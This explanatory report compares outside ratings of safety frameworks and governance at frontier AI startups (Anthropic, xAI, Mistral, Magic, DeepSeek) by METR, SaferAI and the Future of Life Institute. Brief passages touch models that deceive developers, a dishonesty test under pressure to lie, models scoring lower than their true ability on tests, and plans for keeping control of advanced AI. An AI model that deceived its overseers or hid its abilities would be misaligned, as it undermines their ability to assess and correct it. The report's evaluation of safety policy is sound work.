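# Outside ratings of safety leadership and safety frameworks at frontier AI startups founded since 2020

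## The Seoul commitments and which firms published a safety framework

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers and governments worry that such models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, or that developers could lose control of them. Since 2023, many of these companies have written policies for handling such risks, and outside groups now check both the policies and the companies themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of the published policies. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores each policy on how much it commits the company to do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades the companies' practices more broadly.

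Some of the companies under review are giants such as Google and Meta. Others started after 2020 and became prominent within a few years: Anthropic, which makes Claude; xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok; Mistral, in Paris; and DeepSeek, in Hangzhou. Magic, a smaller American firm, builds models that write code. Outsiders learn about a young private company's safety plans mainly from what it chooses to publish, and several of these firms have published no plan.

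### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, which catalogues these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), traces the idea to its own 2023 proposal. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September.

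A safety framework depends on thresholds, levels of capability or risk at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached it if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. If testing showed that a model had reached the threshold, Anthropic had to apply its ASL-3 standard, a stricter set of protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The phrase "significantly help" leaves Anthropic plenty of room to decide when a model has crossed the threshold.

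### The promise made in Seoul

Before May 2024, each company decided for itself whether to write a safety framework. On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to a common set of commitments, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four of the sixteen were startups founded since 2020: Anthropic, Inflection AI, Mistral and xAI. The rest were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai.

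The signatories promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. AGORA (2024), a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs and is fairly specific about what a framework should cover. Each company is to assess risks before it deploys a model and, where appropriate, before and during training. It is to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would breach them. It must also say how it will keep risks under the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. In the most demanding clause, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk under the threshold. The last paragraphs cover internal responsibility, public disclosure and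 the role of outsiders in assessing risk.

The Seoul commitments are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for breaking them. Each company sets its own risk thresholds and may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, if the harm of disclosure is out of proportion to the benefit to society. The promises apply only to "frontier AI", which the signatories defined as models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. A company with less advanced models could therefore argue that the commitments don't yet apply to it.

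Four more companies signed on February 7, 2025, three days before the summit opened in Paris. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI. That made twenty signatories, seven of them startups founded since 2020.

### What the companies had ready for Paris

On the day of the deadline, xAI (2025) had a draft. It applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it covered no version of Grok then in use. xAI said it would release an updated version within three months. The final text, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated August 20, more than six months after the draft.

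In its Seoul Commitment Tracker, the nonprofit technology watchdog The Midas Project graded what each of the original sixteen signatories had produced. On February 19, 2025, it announced that ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise (The Midas Project, 2025). Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six organisations received an F. The ten included Mistral, xAI and Meta, although Meta had published a framework. The Midas Project found every company's thresholds vague and incomplete. It gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI credit for addressing biological weapons and cybersecurity, and for considering models that act autonomously or deceive their developers.

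The tracker describes its grades as one opinionated view of the commitments as written, not to be taken too seriously. That seems right, since the choice between a B- and a C+ for Anthropic is a matter of taste, but anyone could check whether Mistral had published a framework.

### METR's list

METR keeps a list of AI companies' safety frameworks, which it first posted on its website on February 8, 2025. For each company, the list gives the framework's name and the dates it was published and revised. METR does not grade the frameworks, so a thin one gets the same kind of entry as a thorough one. It warns in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that indexing a document "should not be considered an endorsement of their substance".

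By December 2025 the list included twelve frameworks. Three came from startups founded since 2020 (Anthropic, Magic and xAI) and nine from other signatories: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and OpenAI. METR named six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The startups did worse as a group, with three of seven having a framework on the list, compared with nine of the other thirteen signatories.

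The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) updates the record for Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek to June 3, 2026. Newer documents from METR and xAI extend the record for two of these firms. In the table, "not by" gives the latest date on which METR or the Future of Life Institute recorded that a firm had no framework of its own.

| Firm | Founded | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Latest known version |
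|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | May 2024 | September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, on METR's list in November 2026 |
| Magic | 2022 | February 2025 | By December 2025 | AGI Readiness Policy, on METR's list in December 2025 |
| xAI | 2023 | May 2024 | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, effective June 30, 2026 |
| Mistral | 2023 | May 2024 | Not by June 2026 | None |
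| Inflection AI | 2022 | May 2024 | Not by December 2025 | None |
| MiniMax | 2021 | February 2025 | Not by December 2025 | None |
| 01.AI | 2023 | February 2025 | Not by December 2025 | None |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | No | Not by June 2026 | None |

Cohere and Z.ai were both founded in 2019, and both signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Cohere has published a safety framework, but Z.ai had not done so by June 2026.

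DeepSeek signed a different set of AI safety commitments, published in 2024 by a research institute under China's industry ministry, one of which is to define "realistic safety risk baselines". The Future of Life Institute lists the commitments for reference only, because DeepSeek has never turned them into its own policy.

Mistral's position has become more awkward as its models have improved. On October 6, 2026, it launched a preview of Mistral Large 4 and announced that it would release the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, it was having cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities test the model for weaknesses. Such testing is useful, but a framework would specify in advance which results would stop the release of the weights. Mistral advertises the model as among the world's top five on an index of cybersecurity skill, and no one can recall weights once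 they are public.

The last column of the table goes out of date quickly. METR lists five versions of Anthropic's policy since February 2026, from 3.0 to 3.4. An outside rating applies only to the version the raters used, which is not always the newest. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute used the August 2025 version of xAI's framework, though xAI had replaced it in December 2025.

### What the frameworks have in common

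In December 2025, METR also compared the contents of the twelve frameworks and recorded which companies included each of nine elements. The table shows the results for the three young firms.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, of 12 | Anthropic | Magic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
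| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Yes | No | No |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accountability | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Process for updating the policy | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR found all nine elements in Anthropic's framework, seven in Magic's and six in xAI's. The two rows on halting are the most informative, because the signatories in Seoul had promised to hold back both development and deployment if they could not control a risk. Magic's framework had conditions for stopping development but not deployment, while xAI's had conditions for stopping deployment but not development. The row on drawing out full abilities also matters, because a model can do badly on a test if the testers prompt it poorly or give it no tools.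 A company that doesn't guard against this may conclude that its model is under a threshold when it isn't.

METR also remarks that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmarks, unlike most of the others. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks that yields a score. In its August 2025 framework, xAI used a benchmark of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. For loss of control, xAI used MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. To pass, a model needed a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2.

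An outsider with access to the test could check a numerical threshold, unlike Anthropic's "significantly help." But xAI's figure for weapons measures how often the model answers rather than how much it knows. A model with real expertise in nerve agents would pass if it nearly always refused, and anyone who found a way around the refusals could then use that expertise. Magic described dangerous abilities directly. One of its levels was a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws at least tenfold. But Magic called these levels illustrative and promised to develop the detailed tests before it deployed frontier coding models.

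A "yes" in METR's comparison means that the element is present, however weakly the company has worded it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (SaferAI, 2025) scores how firmly the companies bind themselves. Two of the three columns in METR's comparison describe texts that are no longer in force. In its newest framework, xAI (2026) commits to developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable, and to carrying out a full risk assessment at least once a year. These commitments at least partly fill two of the gaps METR found. However, xAI has removed the 1-in-20 figure from the section on weapons, where it now writes that it "may utilize" benchmarks and gives no pass mark.

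### From promise to legal duty

Much of this rewriting has followed the timing of new rules in California and Europe, which have turned parts of the Seoul commitments into legal obligations. California's governor signed the state's law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a developer must publish a framework on its website, post a report before it makes a new frontier model available to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents.

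SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a company that ignores its own policy now breaks the law, not just a voluntary commitment. The law lets each company set its own thresholds, but the company must describe how it defines and assesses them. According to TensorFeed, an AI news site, SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A small firm such as Magic could stay below both the computing and revenue limits for a long time.

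xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) carries the date December 30, two days before SB 53 took effect, and opens with a statement that it complies with the law. Anthropic went about it differently and wrote a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the Future of Life Institute dates to March 2026. In it Anthropic uses figures close to the statute's: more than 50 deaths in a single incident, or a billion dollars in damage. It reserves the Responsible Scaling Policy for more extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence. Anyone who reads only the better-known policy will miss what Anthropic has written to satisfy the law.

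In Europe the duty comes from the AI Act, and companies can show compliance by voluntarily following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic and Mistral have signed the whole Code, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and DeepSeek has taken no public position. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) addresses that chapter to providers of models with "systemic risk". For now that means models trained with more than 10^25 operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this class. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. xAI's latest framework, which borrows much of its vocabulary from the Code, took effect a month earlier.

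The Code's publication rules are very different from SB 53's. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory must have its framework ready at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. Signatories are required to publish only high-level summaries, and only where these are needed to reduce risks. They need not publish any summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than others.

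Mistral can therefore file a complete framework with EU regulators without publishing it, and METR's list would not include it. Whether Mistral has to file one depends on how much computing power it uses for training. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. At that rate, a model with 49 billion active parameters, like Mistral Large 4, passes the EU's threshold after about 34 trillion tokens. The blank beside Mistral's name in the table means that the public has no framework to read, though regulators may have one. A private filing would not meet Mistral's Seoul commitment, because the company promised in 2024 to publish its framework.

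## SaferAI's scores for what the frameworks promise

SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 34%, the highest score of the twelve it rated. The scores appear in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which was published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026. The paper covers the same twelve companies as METR's comparison, so firms without a framework, such as Mistral and DeepSeek, have no score.

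The paper describes the frameworks as they stood in late 2025. The authors rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic released version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The current version, 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), took effect on July 8. xAI has also replaced the August 2025 text that the authors scored. SaferAI has updated its ratings since the paper, most recently in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

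### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI scores the frameworks on 65 criteria in four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company works out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and where it sets its thresholds. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

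SaferAI scores a framework on each criterion at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the matter, 50% if it handles it moderately well but leaves important gaps, and 100% only if it meets the highest possible standard. SaferAI then takes weighted averages, giving more weight to the criteria it considers more important.

A company scores higher for writing "we will" than "we may consider", because outsiders can show that it broke a promise only if it made a definite one. xAI lost marks because its February 2025 draft committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, while the August version said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. The authors acknowledge that a company can weaken its text without weakening its practice. But xAI gave no clear reason for the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether its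 practice changed too.

The scores for protecting a model's weights against theft show how SaferAI's scoring works. xAI got 0% because it wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" but gave no details. Anthropic got 40%. For ASL-2, its basic standard, it listed measures in six areas, including its supply chain, offices and workforce. For the stricter ASL-3, it described only the results it wanted. Part of the score depends on proof that the measures are good enough. Anthropic got 25% on that part because it tests its security but doesn't show in advance that it will be enough. Amazon scored highest, with 74%. It wrote nearly three pages on security and named the encryption standards it uses.

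By SaferAI's definitions, xAI's sentence looks more like a 10%, the mark for a matter that a framework barely acknowledges. Correcting it would add less than half a point to xAI's total, but there are 780 such marks, and many are judgement calls. SaferAI uses seven levels, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which proposed grading frameworks from A to F, warned that even six levels of quality might be hard to tell apart.

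Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree about a score. Two researchers reviewed all the initial scores for consistency, and the team published the quotations and reasoning behind each one so readers can dispute them. That is a good response to the criticism that the scores are arbitrary, but small differences between them still aren't meaningful. OpenAI scored 33%, one point behind Anthropic, and a few different judgments could reverse their order.

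### The scores of Anthropic, xAI and Magic

| | Anthropic | xAI | Magic | Median of 12 | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 22% | 12% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 21% | 14% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 5% | 8% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 16% | 10% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 16% | 11% | 18% | 51% |

The four groups count equally, so the overall score is their average. xAI's scores of 22, 21, 5 and 16 give it an overall score of 16.

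xAI came close to Anthropic on identifying risks and equalled it on analysing them. It broke down the making of a biological or chemical weapon with AI into five steps, which the authors call the leading practice in the industry. It also said what scale of harm it had in mind: more than a hundred deaths, or over a billion dollars in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

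The 5% for risk treatment is the lowest of the twelve scores because xAI wrote so little in its August 2025 framework about how it would prevent these disasters. It gave more detail on how someone might misuse Grok. Besides the single sentence on security, it listed safeguards such as refusing harmful requests, without specifying which ones a model needs at each level of capability.

xAI may protect its models better than its framework suggests. SaferAI scores only the text, and the authors concede that they could underrate a careful company that publishes little. They reply that their criteria cover things a company ought to document publicly. Taking promises at face value can also flatter a company: xAI lost no marks for releasing Grok 4 without the test results it had promised to share.

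Companies also have a legal reason to promise less. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a detailed commitment carries more risk than a vague one. The authors respond that this risk is part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

Two of SaferAI's judgements on xAI seem inconsistent with the text of xAI's framework. xAI got 50% for its policy on halting work when safeguards fall short, the same as Anthropic. But Anthropic had committed to pausing training, while xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. Under SaferAI's rule about discretionary language, the two should have scored differently. The other judgement seems too harsh. SaferAI writes that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards, and gives a refusal rate above 99% as an example of what it wants.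 But xAI's August 2025 limit of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions was measurable, though looser.

Anthropic's lead comes mostly from treatment and governance. It was the only company to specify how often it would test its models by both elapsed time and added computing power, which earned it a rare 100%. Like every other company, it did much worse on measures against losing control of a model, where the median was 6%. Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" that such a model would be safe, but gave no plan for producing one. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

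Magic scored below the median in all four groups. It did best on details such as numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities, where its 25% tied the highest mark any company received. It offered little on how disasters might unfold or on the safeguards that would prevent them. SaferAI judges Magic by the same 65 criteria as Google, including several about committees and audits, which a small firm like Magic is less likely to have.

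A company that adopted the best provision any rated company has on each criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. SaferAI calls this score the peer ceiling and argues that companies could do much better without inventing anything, since each of these provisions is already in at least one company's framework.

The authors consider Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to be at the frontier, but other companies earned the best mark on 24 of the 65 criteria. The authors suggest that the leading firms may have something to learn from the others, or that the others may promise more because they face less pressure to follow through.

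Even a company at the peer ceiling would miss about half the marks, because SaferAI took its standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Those industries built up their safety practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents. The criteria come from a risk management framework that three of the paper's authors had helped to write. All twelve AI companies scored 0% on stating their acceptable risk as a probability multiplied by a severity, and it isn't clear that any of them could calculate a credible figure.

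Stelling and colleagues call the standard aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They defend the standard by arguing that regulators and investors may expect AI companies to give the same assurance as other dangerous industries. They also argue that some AI disasters could be irreversible, which would leave no chance to learn by trial and error.

This defence is stronger for low scores in risk analysis than for low scores in governance. The peer ceiling is only 28% for risk analysis, where the methods may not exist yet, but 75% for governance, where companies can copy arrangements that banks and nuclear operators already use.

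### Who decides and who checks

SaferAI's governance scores are the closest it comes to rating safety leadership. The table shows the scores on ten of the criteria. The paper gives only an upper limit for xAI's board score.

| What SaferAI looks for | Anthropic | xAI | Highest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each major risk | 50% | 25% | 75% (Microsoft) |
| A management committee for risk | 0% | 0% | 90% (G42) |
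| Rules for deciding whether a model goes ahead | 75% | 10% | 75% (six companies) |
| An executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Risk reports to senior management and the board | 75% | 0% | 75% (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Internal audit | 25% | 10% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| External audit | 75% | 10% | 90% (G42) |
| A board committee for risk | 25% | 10% or less | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) |
| An oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
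| Protection for staff who raise concerns | 90% | 75% | 90% (Anthropic) |

Only Anthropic documents a post that resembles an executive risk officer. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to train or deploy models and oversees how the company carries out the policy. GovAI notes that Anthropic had promised to appoint one since the first version of its policy. G42 and Cohere got 25% for partial equivalents, and the other nine companies, including xAI and Magic, got 0%.

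This officer's independence is doubtful. Under version 2.2, the officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model was safe enough. A risk officer is a better check when someone else makes the decision and the officer can challenge it. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic intended the officer to make decisions or challenge them, but still gave it 75%.

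The risk officer post also counts for less than its prominence suggests, making up less than 1% of a company's overall score. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published SaferAI's governance marks from July 2025 with their weights. The risk officer makes up 17% of a subgroup on advice and challenge, that subgroup makes up 20% of governance, and governance makes up a quarter of the total.

Anthropic's score for external audit shows another weakness of the method. Anthropic got 75% for promising an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers would check "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." They could confirm that Anthropic had followed its policy without checking whether the safeguards worked. SaferAI acknowledges that it scores whether a process exists, not how good it is. A company could hire weak auditors, or set its thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model,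 and still score well. SaferAI says that judging quality would require internal documents and test data.

Anthropic's board had no risk committee, but it approved changes to the policy and received reports on the company's models' capabilities and safeguards. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that Anthropic consulted on policy changes, received the same reports. No other company described a clear equivalent.

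xAI did well on protecting staff who report violations, including those who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety. But its framework barely explained how the company decides whether to release a model, and it provided for no regular risk reports to senior management. An xAI employee could raise an alarm without a clear idea of who would act on it. Magic's framework gave an internal team the job of running tests for early warnings, but had almost nothing on the company's governance structure and no internal audit.

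G42, an Abu Dhabi company, was the only one of the twelve with a formal management committee for risk. It ranks third overall with 24%, and SaferAI helped write its framework. A footnote discloses this, but the description of the scoring process mentions no special arrangement for G42. The conflict of interest also affects the peer ceiling. G42 scored 90% for its committee and the next best company scored 25%, a difference that adds about four points to the governance ceiling of 75% on the July 2025 weights. Others can check G42's marks against the published reasoning, but it would have been better for someone outside SaferAI to score that framework.

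### The rounds of October 2024 and July 2025

SaferAI first rated AI companies in October 2024. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported the results in TIME. Anthropic came first of the six companies, and xAI came last with 0 out of 5. SaferAI also rated risk management at Mistral and Meta "very weak," and rated it "weak" at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neither xAI nor Mistral had a safety framework at the time.

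In that round, SaferAI counted everything the companies had made public, including system cards and research papers. By July 2025, it was scoring only the frameworks, on 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI explains that a framework is a continuing commitment, whereas a system card or paper may describe something the company did once. It also wanted to stop favouring large companies that publish a lot. As a side effect, Mistral, which SaferAI once rated "very weak", now gets no score.

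In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored higher in October 2024, but the drop doesn't show that either had become less careful, because SaferAI had changed what it counted and how it scored it. For example, Anthropic published research in 2022 on open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for harms nobody has listed in advance. Under the newer rules, that work earns nothing unless Anthropic's framework commits the company to continuing it.

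The July 2025 scores are easier to compare with the paper's, since SaferAI kept the 65 criteria. xAI's score fell from 18% to 16% because SaferAI had only the February draft to score in July, and the August text was weaker in several places. Anthropic's score fell by one point, although it issued no new version of its policy between the two rounds. Some of its individual marks changed much more. For naming an owner for each major risk, Anthropic got 25% in the July marks that the Future of Life Institute published and 50% in the paper. SaferAI's reading of the policy had probably changed, so a change of a point or two in a company's total shouldn't be attributed to its framework unless the text also changed.

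## The Future of Life Institute's graded index

SaferAI scores only what companies write in their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also covers how a company tests its models, what harm the models have done, who controls the company and what its leaders say in public. In the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, Anthropic ranked first of nine companies, with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. The institute still featured that edition on its home page in early December 2026, so these are its latest grades.

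### How the panel grades

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026. Most of it came from public sources, such as company policies, news reports and model cards (documents that companies release with a model to report its tests and limits). The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey. It sorted the evidence into six domains and gave it to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

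Each expert gave the companies letter grades in the domains closest to their field, and could weigh the indicators however they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score.

| Domain (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Z.ai | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
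|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms (9) | B- | C | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B- | C+ | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | F | F | F | F |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B- | D | D | D- | D- |
| Overall grade | C+ | C | D- | F | F | F |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

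The existential safety grade covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. None of the nine companies did better than a D+.

Nobody outside the panel can work out exactly why a company got its grade, because the institute publishes the evidence and some of the experts' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential. An average of D could mean that every expert gave a D, or that they split between C and F. Keeping the individual grades confidential makes the final grades harder to dispute than SaferAI's marks.

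The letter grades also exaggerate small gaps. The institute appears to round scores down. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 became a C. OpenAI got a C+ in the previous edition with 2.31, so a drop of 0.03 points lowered its grade. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C+ in one paragraph and a C in the table. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. Any score below 0.7 is an F, so xAI and Mistral got the same grade although xAI's score was nearly twice Mistral's.

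### The companies that did not answer

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute had welcomed answers from five companies, including xAI, for the December 2025 edition.

A company can score much lower on the index if it doesn't disclose information. This is clearest for whistleblowing, where the Future of Life Institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items and gave a 0 wherever it had no information. Google DeepMind has no public policy, but it described its internal one in the survey and averaged 5.6, almost the same as Anthropic's 5.7. Mistral, which states on its website that it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, averaged 0.5. DeepSeek got 0, and xAI got 1.0 based on its answers to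 the previous survey.

A low grade may mean that a company does little about safety, or only that it publishes little. The institute concedes that it has trouble telling which. It also can't verify what companies report and has to assume that they are telling the truth. It therefore concentrates on indicators where public evidence shows meaningful differences, which helps in comparing Anthropic with OpenAI but is much less useful for assessing DeepSeek or Mistral. Several of their Fs are better read as a lack of evidence than as a sign of bad practice. Still, all three failing companies had the chance to supply the evidence but didn't.

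Another objection is that the institute itself campaigns for limits on AI. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed the institute's open letter of October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The grading sheet on public statements labels the letter "the FLI's superintelligence statement", but the sheet that defines the indicator doesn't mention the connection. It should, because a company can lose marks for declining to join the institute's campaign.

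The effect on the grades is probably small. If an expert weighed all ten information-sharing indicators equally, each would account for a sixtieth of the overall score. Going from an F to an A on the survey indicator would then add about 0.07 points. That would have lifted xAI to a D-, but DeepSeek and Mistral would still have been far short of one. The open letter matters even less for comparing the startups, because no leader of Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral signed it. Among the nine companies, only Z.ai's chief executive did. The institute's main safeguard is leaving the grading to outsiders, whom it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But the panel leans towards people who already worry about AI. Sneha Revanur runs a group that advocates regulating it, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk.

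### xAI's fall from fourth to seventh

The institute published its first index, which covered six companies, in late 2024. The Summer 2026 index is the fourth edition. Anthropic's score has hardly changed since the third, which the institute published in December 2025.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67, C+ (1st) | 2.66, C+ (1st) | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31, C+ (2nd) | 2.28, C (2nd) | -0.03 |
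| Meta | 1.10, D (6th) | 1.32, D+ (4th) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12, D (5th) | 0.88, D- (5th) | -0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98, D- (8th) | 0.87, D- (6th) | -0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17, D (4th) | 0.65, F (7th) | -0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02, D (7th) | 0.47, F (8th) | -0.55 |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33, F (9th) | |

xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh got attention in the press, including in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The ranking is a poor guide to what happened, though. In December only 0.19 points separated xAI in fourth place from Alibaba Cloud in eighth, so a modest drop could have cost it several places. The drop in its score was large, but DeepSeek lost slightly more and slipped only one place.

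The domain grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) help show where scores fell. xAI went from a D to an F in governance and from a C to a D in information sharing, the two domains where an unanswered survey would lower grades most. Its safety framework grade also fell from a D+ to a D, although the experts had the same August 2025 text both times. They may have become stricter, or Trager, who joined the panel between editions, may have graded differently from the others. DeepSeek had no framework in either edition, and its governance grade fell from D to F without any reported case of retaliation against staff. Differences in grading could easily account for a change of a few tenths of a point between editions.

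DeepSeek may also drop out of the index. It had no model in the top ten when the institute chose companies in April 2026, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued research. DeepSeek has since released a newer model, V4.

### Who holds authority over safety

Anthropic got a B for governance, the highest grade in that domain. It is a public benefit corporation, so its charter commits it to a purpose besides profit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. The Future of Life Institute notes that a large enough majority of stockholders can change this arrangement.

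The experts also credited Anthropic for its Responsible Scaling Officer. They had version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, under which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Trust are told promptly, but the institute couldn't tell whether either could veto the decision. So in practice, authority over safety at Anthropic rests mainly with Amodei and the officer he works alongside.

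Good structures don't guarantee that leaders know how customers use their models. Krishan (2026) recounts in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's technology had played a part in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran, which reportedly killed about 120 children. Amodei said he didn't know how the system had been used, but that even such a use would not break the company's rules, because a human had made the final decision. The panel criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements" but still gave the company a B- for current harms, partly because it had refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

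xAI came off much worse. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and listed no progress since the previous edition. The experts wrote that xAI's framework named nobody with authority to decide on releases, and no body to advise, audit or oversee whoever does. The thresholds were therefore "effectively non-binding" in their view. The text supports them: xAI wrote that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified, without saying who would weigh them. But xAI had already replaced that text, so the criticism may not apply to its current framework.

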